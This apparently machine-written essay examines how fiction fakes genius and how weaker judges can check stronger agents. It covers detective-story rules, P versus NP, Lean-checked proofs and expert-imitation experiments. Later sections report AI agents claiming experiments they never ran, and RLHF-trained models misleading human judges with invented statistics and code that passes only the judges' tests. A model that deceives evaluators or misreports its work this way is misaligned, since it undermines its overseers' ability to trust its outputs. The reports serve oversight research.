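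Conan Doyle's detective work gives some idea of how well Holmes's methods work on problems the author didn't invent. *Some Personalia About Mr. Sherlock Holmes* (Conan Doyle, 1917) describes a man who drew forty pounds from his bank and vanished from a large London hotel, leaving his evening clothes in his room. Relatives feared murder. Conan Doyle reasoned that a man who takes out all his money means to disappear. The man had probably left between eleven and half past, while guests were returning from the theatres, because the night porter would have noticed him later. Conan Doyle inferred from the hour that he was catching a train, and that he would go to a big terminus, where he could get lost in the crowd. The Scottish expresses left at about midnight, so Conan Doyle concluded that the man was in Glasgow or Edinburgh. He had gone to Edinburgh.

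The reasoning is impressive, but it is only one case, and Conan Doyle picked it because it had gone well. He also reported some that hadn't. When a burglar broke into the village inn near his house, the local constable, "with no theories at all", caught the culprit. By then Conan Doyle had concluded only that the burglar was a left-handed man with nails in his boots. He never solved the mystery of a registered letter from Canada, addressed to a man several years dead, that contained two blank sheets of paper. He claimed that, with one exception, his attempts to use Holmes's methods had never entirely failed, but he didn't say how many attempts he had made.

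### Declaring that the plan works

According to Arbital's summary of the guide, the gap between an idea that seems great and one that works is much greater in real life than in fiction. A Codidact contributor shows how easily an author can close it. A character with an IQ of 1,000 says he can predict a coin flip and calls heads, and the author writes that the coin lands heads. The author can then add that the character read the thrower's muscles and knew the coin was a 1968 quarter.

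A plausible battle plan in a novel uses the same trick less openly. Suppose the plan has eight steps, each with a 90% chance of working. Each step seems reasonable to readers who consider it alone, but if the steps are independent, the plan has only a 43% chance of working. The author makes every step succeed, and readers remember the general as having foreseen everything.

Conan Doyle was cheerful about using this power. When an alarmed editor told him there was no second line of rails at a certain point, he answered, "I make one." He was less confident about "Silver Blaze", a story about a missing racehorse, because he knew little about racing. A critic in a sporting paper worked out that, under the real rules, half the characters would have gone to jail and the rest would have been banned from the sport for life.

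Conan Doyle's best-known mistake is in "The Adventure of the Priory School", where Holmes looks at a bicycle track on a damp moor and says which way the rider was going. By 1917 Conan Doyle had received perhaps twenty letters, from places as remote as Labrador and Tibet, all insisting that the deduction was impossible. He had thought that the way the back wheel's track overlay the front wheel's would show the direction. Eventually he tried it with his own bicycle. He admitted in his memoirs that his correspondents were right, because the back wheel's track lies on top whichever way the bicycle is moving.

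He then defended Holmes by arguing instead that wheels sink deeper going uphill than down on soft, hilly ground, so the depth of the track on a slope shows the direction of travel. That sounds reasonable, but so did the first explanation, and he doesn't mention testing the second on a moor in either of his accounts.

You can work out which way a bicycle was going if its track bends. The back wheel always points at the spot where the front wheel touches the ground. If you draw a tangent forwards from any point on the back wheel's track, it meets the front wheel's track at the same distance every time, the distance between the wheels. If you draw it in the wrong direction, the distance generally varies. So Holmes could have reached his answer, but not by Conan Doyle's original reasoning. Thousands of readers must have accepted that reasoning before anyone tried it with a bicycle, and a judge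 who can only ask whether a plan sounds right is no better placed than they were.

### Months into seconds

The three artifices all take time, but as Larry Niven observed, an author can spend months on what a character does in seconds. The podcast Writing Excuses likewise tells writers, in *Characters Who Are Smarter Than You Are*, that readers are amazed if a character instantly produces a clever answer that the writer needed a while to find. Niven added that superhumanly intelligent characters are still very hard to write.

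If the contributor spent three hours a day on the battle plan for two weeks, it took 42 hours. The soldier comes up with it in one minute, so he appears to think about 2,500 times as fast as the contributor.

Extra thinking time adds little depth to a brute-force search. A chess player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so looking one turn further ahead takes about 30 times as much work. Looking two turns further takes 900 times as much, and three takes 27,000 times. Someone with 2,500 times as long to think could therefore look only two turns further. A player who could tell at a glance which three moves deserved attention could use the same extra time to look seven turns further. That judgment is a large part of what makes a player strong, and a weak player doesn't acquire it by studying one position for longer.

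Working backwards avoids some of this difficulty. The five-move study is nine turns long, counting both sides, and Costeff built it by asking about one turn at a time and letting a program check the result. But he needed the final checkmate before he could ask the first question. Card likewise needed the idea of fighting in three dimensions before he could design battles around it. An author who wants a character to discover something nobody has thought of, such as a correct new theory of physics, has no answer to start from. Yudkowsky says of his artifices that "You cannot get something for nothing", but that an author can sometimes get out more intelligence than they put in as labour.

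## Solutions the audience can check

The device that requires the least fakery is a problem whose answer the audience can check. Readers can confirm that 83 times 97 is 8,051, for example, but not that a fictional battle plan would have worked. The author gives the audience everything needed to solve the problem, lets them fail, and then shows them the answer. Because they can see that it's right and that they missed it, they have some evidence that it was hard to find.

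### The rules of fair play

Between the world wars, detective writers drew up rules for this. In *Twenty Rules for Writing Detective Stories*, Van Dine (1928) called the detective story "a sporting event" in which the author must outwit the reader by sheer ingenuity. Ronald Knox, an English priest who wrote detective novels, published ten rules in 1929, according to the Open University's *The rules of detective fiction*. He reprinted them with comments in *Detective Story Decalogue* (Knox, 1939).

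Both men insisted that readers see every clue the detective sees. Knox made fun of the detective who picks something up from the ground, whispers "Ha!" and refuses to let his friend look. He wrote that any writer can create a mystery that way. The skill lies in openly showing readers clues whose meaning they miss.

Other rules keep the list of possible answers short. The culprit has to be somebody the reader already knows, and the solution can't involve magic or an undiscovered poison. Knox allowed at most one secret passage, and only in the kind of house that might have one. When he put one in a novel, he first mentioned that the house had belonged to Catholics in the days of persecution. A short list makes the answer easier to check as well as to find. If only eight people could have committed the murder, a reader can confirm the solution by checking that the other seven are ruled out,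 which wouldn't be enough if the killer might be a stranger.

A right answer can also come from luck, so both lists require the detective to reason. Van Dine compared a detective who doesn't analyse the clues to a schoolboy who copies answers from the back of the arithmetic book. Knox wrote that a detective may look for a lost will inside the grandfather clock because he would have hidden it there himself, but not on an unaccountable instinct.

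One of Knox's rules, which bars Chinese people from appearing in the story, does nothing to keep the puzzle fair. The Open University interprets it as a response to the racist stock villains of the period's fiction, though the rule's wording reflects the same prejudice.

The cousins Frederic Dannay and Manfred Lee, writing as Ellery Queen, explicitly promised their readers a fair puzzle. In their early novels, starting with *The Roman Hat Mystery* (1929), they interrupted the story shortly before the solution to tell readers that they now had every fact they needed. Adding another clue after this challenge to the reader would have broken the promise, and anyone could turn back and check that the necessary facts were there.

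Conan Doyle's "Silver Blaze" has a famous fair clue. Somebody leads a racehorse out of its stable at night. Readers learn that a dog was in the stable and that the boys asleep above it heard nothing. Holmes points out that the dog must have kept quiet, and infers that it knew the visitor. Most readers presumably don't put the two facts together, but anyone can follow the inference once Holmes has made it. By 1928 other writers had copied the trick so often that Van Dine put it on his list of worn-out devices.

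Readers will find it harder to check that no other explanation fits. Somebody in the story drugs a stable boy's supper, so a sceptical reader could ask whether a stranger drugged the dog. Holmes has further clues that point to the horse's trainer, but the reader has to weigh those too.

Van Dine accepted that a writer who plays fair can't fool every reader. He wrote that some readers will be as shrewd as the author and will name the culprit as soon as the detective does. Readers who don't solve the mystery can compare themselves with the detective's friend, whom Knox wanted to be very slightly less intelligent than the average reader.

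Readers can confirm that the solution follows from the clues and that they overlooked it, but they can't confirm that anyone worked it out, because a dull detective who got the solution from the author would give the same explanation.

### Readers against one author

In 2015, near the end of his long serial *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky made his readers find the hero's solution. The serial retells J. K. Rowling's stories with a scientifically minded Harry. At the end of chapter 113, Harry stands naked, holding only his wand, in front of the villain Voldemort and 36 of his followers. Yudkowsky gave readers 60 hours to post a way for Harry to avoid immediate death. If nobody did, they would get "a shorter and sadder ending".

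His terms served the same purpose as the rules of detective fiction. Harry could use only abilities the story had already shown, and nobody was coming to rescue him. He couldn't persuade Voldemort to become good. Voldemort's followers would attack if Harry raised his wand or spoke in anything but Parseltongue, the language of snakes, in which the story's characters cannot lie.

Readers posted many plans, and the story continued to its longer ending. In the next chapter, Harry uses Transfiguration, magic that turns one material into another, to make carbon threads too fine to see, and kills the followers with them. One reader who had avoided other people's suggestions thought of two types of solution within a minute, one of them based on Transfiguration, but took longer to work out a complete plan.

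A crowd of readers can solve an author's problem even if nearly every one of them fails. If each reader has only a 1% chance of finding an answer and they all work independently, 300 readers have a 95% chance that at least one of them will succeed. Somebody then has to pick out the good answer, which is manageable if answers are easy to check.

Yudkowsky had held a trial run earlier in the serial, and worried afterwards that his chapter was an anticlimax, because readers had suggested so many creative ideas that he didn't use. Readers who have seen hundreds of plans will compare the hero's plan with the best of them. One reader defended the chapter by arguing that Harry had been under time pressure and knew less than the readers did.

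Some readers also objected to the problem itself, because they could not believe that Voldemort would let such a dangerous prisoner keep his wand. Yudkowsky had needed to leave Harry a way out, and that made Voldemort look careless. He considered rewriting the scene so that most of the followers were watching the surroundings and one of them had paralysed Harry, leaving his wand pointing at the ground.

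Readers could check whether a plan used only abilities from earlier chapters, but not whether 36 guards would notice a thread forming in the air. The plan's success therefore still depended partly on Yudkowsky deciding that they wouldn't.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

Computer scientists place a yes-or-no question in the class NP if every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the questions a computer can answer quickly without being given a proof.

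In *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, Basu and Sabin (2026) use Sudoku to illustrate the difference between checking a solution and finding one. To check a finished grid, you make sure that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9. A puzzle with 50 blank squares has 9⁵⁰ possible fillings, or about 5 followed by 47 zeros. A good solver never has to consider most of them, and the formal definition concerns how the work grows as grids get larger.

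Nobody had published a proof by late November 2026 that P and NP differ, so every answer that is quick to check might also be quick to find. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that they differ at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve one standard NP problem grows exponentially with the problem's size. He raised it to 96% after both companies proved an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P and NP differ. Solving is probably harder than checking, but for some problems the gap is smaller than many experts had assumed.

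The definition of NP requires short, checkable proofs only for yes answers. A completed grid proves that a Sudoku has a solution, but nobody knows a type of short proof that works for every unsolvable Sudoku. An agent's claim that a problem can't be solved is therefore often much harder to check than a solution.

A weak chess player can verify a forced mate in three because checking a solution involves far fewer lines than searching for one. If each side again has about 30 legal moves, White moves three times and Black twice, so a search through every possibility covers 30⁵ lines, or about 24 million. Somebody checking a proposed solution needs to look at only one White move in each position, so only Black's replies multiply, giving 30 × 30, or 900 lines. If every White move gives check and Black has three legal replies each time, there are nine lines, which a beginner who knows the rules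 can go through.

The check is quick only because the mate is short. In a forced mate in ten, Black replies nine times, and with 30 possible moves for each reply, there are about 20 trillion lines to check.

A positional move, which improves a player's position without forcing anything, may involve too many lines to check. To confirm that Deep Blue's quiet bishop move against Kasparov was the best one, for example, a player would have to compare it with every alternative over the rest of the game. A weak player could read the scores in the machine's log but could not tell whether they were right.

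When an answer is easy to check, a weaker judge can verify that a stronger agent got it right, but this doesn't establish the agent's general ability. The same correct answer could come from deep understanding or from the luckiest of 300 guessers. To estimate ability, the judge also needs to know how many other problems the agent tried and failed to solve.

### A proof that a computer checked

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can't stay extremely focused for long. Mathematicians had settled the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and settles two other well-known conjectures. According to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), the models produced the proof on 18 October, and a version in the proof-checking language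 Lean was ready the next day. OpenAI announced the result a week later in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

A proof in Lean spells out every step, and a small program uses fixed rules to check that each one follows from those before it. The program could never have found the proof, but it can certify work that experts had failed to produce for 35 years. Aaronson wrote that Lean certifies the correctness of the algebraic result well beyond what mathematicians normally demand of a journal paper. Since nobody knew a proof beforehand, nobody could have planted one for the models to find.

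*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. If somebody typed "or" instead of "and", so that only one number in each pair had to be prime, the statement would follow from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Comparing the formal statement with the intended one takes expertise, but usually far less work than checking a long proof line by line.

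Leech and colleagues also give a success rate, which readers need to judge general ability. In an earlier set of results, which OpenAI released on 6 October, the model had fully or partly solved 372 of about 4,000 major open problems, or roughly 9%. That is an extraordinary record, but someone who saw only the 372 successes could not have told whether the model solves one open problem in ten or nearly all of them.

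Certifying a proof doesn't require understanding it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses another of the company's proofs, in his own field. He found its crucial idea deep in the paper, introduced as if it were obvious, and wrote that having a Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding". OpenAI calls its manuscripts "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. A reader who goes back over a good detective story sees why the solution is right, but a Lean check alone doesn't explain why a proof works.

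### Research without a cheap check

Most research questions have no automatic checker like Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for running AI models, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

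They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, and their initial ideas were close to the original authors' ideas. But they tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't support. Repeating one task with a different model produced much the same result.

The judges here had spent months on the same questions. Less specialised judges are unreliable at this kind of work. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

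The study covered only two papers, and its graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach, so it provides little evidence of how often agents fail. Comparison with the mathematics is also imperfect because the models were different. The study does show how much expertise a judge may need when there is no easy way to check a solution.

Even so, finding faults was easier than fixing them. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the problems that the human graders later raised and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

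For a larger test, *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories each proposed a follow-up to their own work and listed conditions that a paper on it had to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 papers met all the conditions. Most looked like genuine follow-ups, but 114 (84%) failed an integrity check that compared them with the record of the experiments. They usually failed because they claimed work that the agents had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the record. The other 21 passed the check but also fell short of the scientists' conditions. A judge who can easily reject bad work may still have no easy way to confirm good work.

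### Judging problems one cannot solve

A judge who can't solve a problem may still recognise the right answer, but less reliably than one who can. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured this difference with AI models in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about mathematics and code, and had another model plant errors in them. One kind of error deleted a crucial detail so that, for example, a command meant to remove inactive accounts from a database would remove every account.

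A small model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to repair each answer twice, once with feedback explaining what to fix and once without. The researchers kept the cases in which only the attempt with feedback worked, so each pair contained one right choice. The judge was a more capable model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had also tried to repair the answers.

As a judge, Gemini 3 Flash usually recognised the better answer even when it had failed to repair the error by itself. It chose correctly in 72.2% of the pairs where it had needed feedback to repair the error, and in 87.7% of those where it had not. A verdict of "tie" counted as a mistake.

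The design supports a link between solving and judging, with some limits. A third model, given the correct fix, graded each repair as successful or not, and its grades agreed well with those of human checkers. The harder group contained at most 205 pairs, so chance could easily account for about six points of the 15.5-point gap, but probably not all of it. Subtle errors are presumably harder both to repair and to notice, so the failure to repair them may not have caused the misjudgements. The judge was also more capable than the model whose answers it compared, whereas a reader is less capable than a fictional genius.

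A stronger judge helped only when it was much stronger than the model that wrote the pairs. Qwen3-8B judged its own pairs correctly 67.6% of the time, while the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro was right about 81% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested pairs written by Gemini 3 Flash, again keeping those where only the repair made with feedback had worked. Flash chose correctly in 54.4% of these and Pro in 54.6%.

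Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better when it compared an original answer with a nearly identical copy containing the planted error. It preferred the original between 96.6% and 99.4% of the time across the four kinds of error. These comparisons included easy errors as well as hard ones, but it must also have helped that the two texts differed in only one place. When the two texts were full rewrites, which differ throughout, the judge tended to favour changes of style over the correction that mattered.

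## Expertise borrowed from others, real and imitated

An author who can neither solve a problem nor judge a solution can ask someone who can. Fiction writers often create clever characters this way, by collecting the best work of several specialists and giving it all to one character, who then seems to know more than any of them. An easier method is to imitate only the way specialists sound.

### The chess in *The Queen's Gambit*

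Walter Tevis's novel *The Queen's Gambit* (1983) follows Beth Harmon, an orphan from Kentucky who grows up to beat the best Soviet chess players of the 1960s. Tevis was a keen amateur with a rating of about 1500, according to a reader's letter in Chess History's *Bruce Pandolfini*. By the Elo formula, he would score about one point in a thousand games against a grandmaster rated 2700, so he could hardly have invented Harmon's moves himself. Bruce Pandolfini, a New York chess coach, advised him. But in a passage quoted in chess24's *The Queen's Gambit is out on Netflix*, Pandolfini recalled that when he reread the published novel, he couldn't find any of his major suggestions and thought he had really contributed only the title.

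A novel can describe a game without showing the board, but the 2020 Netflix series had to show positions that any viewer could pause and study. Its makers brought Pandolfini back and also hired Garry Kasparov. In The World's *Garry Kasparov on how 'The Queen's Gambit' brilliantly moves chess skills* (2020), Kasparov said that he concentrated on the top events, the US championship and the games against Soviet players. He insisted on real games because even amateurs can tell from a position whether the chess is serious.

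Harmon therefore plays other people's moves. In Firstpost's *A chess expert examines what were the right moves*, the chess master Dylan Loeb McClain explains that she wins the Kentucky state title with a game played in Riga in 1955, and beats her friend Benny at speed chess with one Paul Morphy played at the Paris Opera in 1858. Her first win in Moscow copies Kasparov's own 1995 victory over Veselin Topalov, according to ChessBase India.

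Harmon's last game, against the world champion Borgov, was the hardest to find. In an interview reposted by London Speaker Bureau Asia, Kasparov said it had to open with the Queen's Gambit and last about 40 moves. It also had to stop for the night in a complicated position, because in the story Benny and his team telephone from New York to help. Kasparov picked a 1993 draw between Vasyl Ivanchuk and Patrick Wolff. The grandmaster Erwin l'Ami, who traced the show's games for a chess magazine, found that Harmon and Borgov follow it for 36 moves. ChessBase's *Chess games in "The Queen's Gambit"* (2021) reports that she then plays differently, and probably better, and wins with a queen sacrifice. Kasparov had used a computer to analyse continuations of this kind. Wolff recognised the game and wrote to him, and Magnus Carlsen, the real world champion at the time, commented in depth on the invented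 ending.

Harmon's moves hold up when experts inspect them because experts and a computer produced them. They are good evidence of strength, but the strength is borrowed. She also plays better than her sources did, because she has Morphy's most famous game and one of Kasparov's wins but none of their losses. L'Ami noticed that she never draws. In 1968 she plays moves from the 1990s against opponents who have had no chance to study the chess of the intervening decades.

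The games are still unrealistic in other ways, even though consultants supplied the moves. McClain points out that the players have two hours for 40 moves, an average of three minutes a move, but take only a few seconds over each. They also talk during games, which the rules forbid. A tournament player will notice both faults, but other viewers may take the speed as a further sign of brilliance.

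### Ten experts and one author

Several consultants can also work on the same problem. Suppose each of ten experts has a 20% chance of finding the key idea a plot needs, and they work independently. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so at least one finds it about 89% of the time. A character who gets credit whenever any of them succeeds will look far more able than each expert alone.

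The author still has to recognise the idea. An author who picks one of the ten proposals at random will get it only 20% of the time, the same as when asking a single expert. If a proposal is easy to check, the author can do much better.

An author who can't check the experts' proposals can look for agreement among them. If the experts who miss the idea all suggest different things, any proposal that two of them share must be the right one, and at least two experts will find it 62% of the time. But if everyone who misses it makes the same mistake, the right answer gets a majority less than 1% of the time. Ten students of one teacher, who all find the idea or all miss it, are no more useful than one expert.

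### A model that outplayed its teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed that agreement alone can make a chess program stronger than the people it learned from. They trained small language models on the written moves from games on the website Lichess, without giving them the rules. They limited the training games to players rated up to 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. The 1000 model reached a rating of about 1450 and the 1300 model about 1500. By the Elo formula, the 1000 model would score about 93% against the strongest players in its data.

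Each model learned how likely people were to play each move. If it chose moves at random according to those probabilities, it reproduced people's blunders too. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under simplified conditions, a model that chooses moves this way can't do better than its best teacher. The gain came from almost always playing the most likely move.

Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position and the other 60% are spread evenly over twelve bad ones, with 5% on each. A model that picks each move as often as players do finds the best move 40% of the time. One that picks the most popular move always finds it, which amounts to a vote among the players. In the real games, picking the most popular move raised the 1000 model's chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average. Much of the gain came from a few positions, presumably ones where many weak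 players go wrong in different ways.

The 1500 model did not surpass the players whose games it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues found that the stronger players' choices in common positions were less varied. They suggested that random slips explain the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not the gap between 1500 and 2000. A vote can remove slips that players make separately, but it can't correct a misunderstanding that most of them share. It also discards the brilliant move that only one player in a hundred would find, which is the move an author most needs when looking for a stroke of genius.

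Zhang and colleagues cautioned that their result did not show that a model could find solutions beyond human experts. That is a limit of voting, and AI models have since gone further by other means, as with the 2026 proof of the local smoothing conjecture. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, a 2025 follow-up by some of the same researchers, distinguishes removing slips from two other ways to surpass one's teachers. One is to rely on whichever teacher knows the subject at hand, and the other is to combine pieces of knowledge that no single teacher had all of. The makers of *The Queen's Gambit* did something like both when they assigned different games to Pandolfini and Kasparov and let a computer improve on Ivanchuk's play.

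### The doctor who knew nothing

Consultants and research take time and money. LitReactor's *It's Made Of SCIENCE* (2013) recommends research, but also says that an expert character can often state a conclusion without the reasoning. In *Jurassic Park*, dinosaurs breed in an all-female population, and the mathematician Ian Malcolm accounts for this by saying that life finds a way. The line explains nothing, but readers accept it because they are more interested in the dinosaurs. This technique fails when the audience can easily check the claim. In a *G.I. Joe* film, the villains' attack depends on ice sinking in water, which viewers can disprove with an ice cube and a glass of water.

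Live audiences can be just as easy to satisfy. In an experiment published in 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly introduced a distinguished-looking actor as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. He lectured on mathematical game theory in medical education, as Knight (1977) describes in *The Dr. Fox Effect*. The researchers had filled his script for both the lecture and the question time with contradictions, invented words and references to unrelated topics. He delivered it with warmth and humour. All three audiences, which included psychiatrists and psychologists, gave more favourable than unfavourable answers on a questionnaire, and nobody realised that the lecture was nonsense.

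The experiment had no sensible lecture for comparison and no test of what anyone had learned. An audience might also enjoy a lecture and rate it highly without believing it had learned much. *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (Ware and Williams, 1974), a controlled study co-written by one of the original researchers, addressed these weaknesses. The same actor recorded six lectures on the biochemistry of memory, an expressive and a flat version each with 26, 14 and 4 teaching points. The researchers divided 207 students at random into six groups, showed each group one lecture, and gave them a questionnaire and a 26-question test.

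| Teaching points covered | Average rating, expressive | Average rating, flat | Average test score, expressive | Average test score, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 58.0 | 48.7 | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| 14 | 59.1 | 35.5 | 10.9 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 53.9 | 34.4 | 9.5 | 8.4 |

When the actor was dull, students rated the lecture with the most content well above the other two. When he was expressive, the three ratings were so close that chance could explain the differences, although students who heard more content did better on the test.

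The test scores also suggest that a charming lecturer may do more than create an illusion of learning. Students answered about two more questions correctly on average after an expressive lecture than after a flat one with the same content. Those who heard four points delivered with enthusiasm did as well as those who heard 26 delivered flatly. Ware and Williams could not tell whether the students had learned more or had tried harder on the test.

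### An equation that meant nothing

A writer can also imitate expertise in a single sentence. For *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 people online with postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research. Each judged the summaries of two real papers, one about food sharing in a fishing and hunting community and the other about job seekers with criminal records. Eriksson added a sentence to one of the two summaries, chosen at random. It gave an equation for a mathematical model of "sequential effects", which had nothing to do with either study.

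On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the summary with the meaningless equation 4.7 points higher on average. The increase was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences and 13.9 among those with degrees in other fields, such as education. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated it 1.3 points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Having read more than a hundred research reports did not reduce the equation's effect.

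The average effect is modest, since individual ratings varied by far more than five points. Most participants had master's degrees and received 50 cents for about five minutes' work, so they may have been less careful than journal reviewers. Eriksson also noted that people who study mathematics may differ from others in more than their training.

In *The Guru Effect*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber explains why obscurity might impress people. He observes that we normally expect what people tell us to be worth the effort of understanding it. When a stranger is obscure, we lower that expectation and soon stop trying. But when we already trust a speaker, we expect extra effort to bring extra reward, so we take the difficulty as a sign of depth. This is often reasonable. For example, a pupil who can't follow a teacher's proof is usually right to believe the theorem.

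The reasoning becomes circular when readers treat the depth they have assumed as new evidence of the author's genius, and then read the next obscure passage even more generously. Sperber doubts that people reading alone do this systematically. In a group of admirers, though, each reader sees how highly the others think of the author and concludes that their own interpretation must have missed something. They compete to find deeper interpretations, which raises the reputation of the author, who may be entirely sincere.

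A novelist can also invent characters who admire the expert. If the other scientists fall silent and exchange glances whenever the heroine speaks, readers can infer that she has said something profound, even if they can't say what it was.

Trust in the speaker can't explain all these results. The host gave Dr Fox an impressive title in 1973, but nobody introduced the actor in the 1974 lectures, and students still preferred the expressive versions.

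The psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer reported an effect in the opposite direction in his 2006 paper "Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity". In one experiment, he used a thesaurus to replace many of the words in graduate school application essays with longer ones. The more words he replaced, the less willing readers were to admit the applicant. In another, readers compared two translations of a passage by the philosopher René Descartes. The harder translation made the author seem less intelligent, even to readers who knew he was Descartes. A hard-to-read typeface also made the author seem less intelligent.

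The Descartes result fits poorly with Sperber's account, because a great reputation did not make difficulty seem like a sign of depth. The most likely way to reconcile the experiments is that Oppenheimer's readers understood the long words. Someone who works out that "utilise" only means "use" knows that the extra effort gained them nothing. Most of Eriksson's readers couldn't work out the equation, so they couldn't discover that it was meaningless, and those with the most relevant training were not impressed. If this is right, jargon slightly too difficult for the audience might make a character seem brilliant, but long synonyms for ordinary words will not.

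### The novice and the two experts

A judge who can't follow an expert is in a worse position when a second expert disagrees. The philosopher Alvin Goldman analysed this problem in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001). A novice hears two supposed experts contradict each other and doesn't know enough to decide the question directly. Goldman identified five kinds of evidence the novice can use:

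- the arguments that each expert gives
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what qualified assessors think of them, including any degrees they have awarded
- signs of a personal interest or bias
- each expert's past record

An impostor can fake much of this. A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true. Goldman suggested that when two experts debate, the novice can still notice if one keeps rebutting the other's objections and gets no effective reply. But a quick, confident talker can give the same impression, and the researchers who coached Dr Fox had prepared his answers as well as his lecture.

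Counting a claim's supporters helps only if they have judged it for themselves. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. They would agree whether the guru was right or wrong, so a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

Dr Fox's credentials were invented, though a suspicious listener could have checked them with a phone call. Personal interests are easy to conceal. A novice who uncovers a bribe has good reason to distrust the expert who took it, but the bribe doesn't show that the other expert knows anything.

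Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the novice's best evidence. A novice who can't calculate when the next solar eclipse will reach a particular town can still check an expert's prediction by being there on the day. An impostor who lies about past successes would still find it hard to fake difficult predictions that the novice hears in advance and then sees come true.

A character can display expertise borrowed from others. In Mark Twain's *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court* (1889), Hank Morgan, a nineteenth-century American, wakes up in the sixth century and faces execution. He happens to remember the date of an eclipse, threatens to blot out the sun, and convinces the crowd that he is a great magician when it goes dark. The prediction was correct, but Hank had done none of the astronomy. If the crowd had asked him for the date of the next eclipse, he probably could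 not have answered. To find out whether expertise belongs to the person displaying it, a judge has to choose the questions and stop anyone from passing the answers along.

### Answers trained to win approval

A deceiver who doesn't know in advance which arguments will impress a novice may be able to find out by trial and error. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines a similar process in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of training AI models. People judge a model's answers, another program learns to imitate their judgements, and training then pushes the model towards answers that this program scores highly. Nobody tells the model to deceive anyone, but a wrong answer that looks right earns the same reward as a right one.

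For one task, the models answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers. Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. For the other task, ten students who could program in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to imitate, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, a standard that roughly matched the students' judgements.

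After training, people approved the models' answers more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On the reading task, when the reward was based on judgements of similar arguments, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. For programs, the figure rose from 30% to 48%. The readers' overall error rate rose from 43% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

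The trained models gave better arguments for their wrong answers. Before training, a model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, or invent irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more persuasive. One reader agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The faulty programs became harder to read, so students relied on their own tests, usually three to five, and the programs often passed them all. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the student's tests but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set but failed the student's first test.

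The people had not become lazier, since the readers used all of their three minutes before and after the model was trained, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The reward for looking right was probably the cause, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

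The time limits made the judges' work difficult. An average passage contained about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That is somewhat under 4,000 words, which takes about a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary speed. The model may have had trouble with the passages too, because it was a version of Llama 2, which can take in only about 4,000 tokens at once. It presumably couldn't read an average passage in full. Learning to argue better may have been easier for it than learning to answer better. Both models in the study were also tiny by the standards of 2026.

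Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that style can sway AI judges too. Developers have proposed giving human judges more help, for instance by having AI models debate in front of them. Wen and colleagues already had a better way to check the programs than the students' impressions. Each problem came with an average of 34 tests, written by people who had no time limit, and a program could not pass them just by looking convincing.

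## Secret knowledge and unequal resources

In Mark Twain's *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court*, Hank Morgan passes for a magician because he knows the date of an eclipse and the crowd doesn't. Writers often give detectives and villains a similar advantage, and game designers give computer opponents extra knowledge or resources. An audience that can't see the advantage will probably mistake its effects for intelligence.

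### What Watson didn't see

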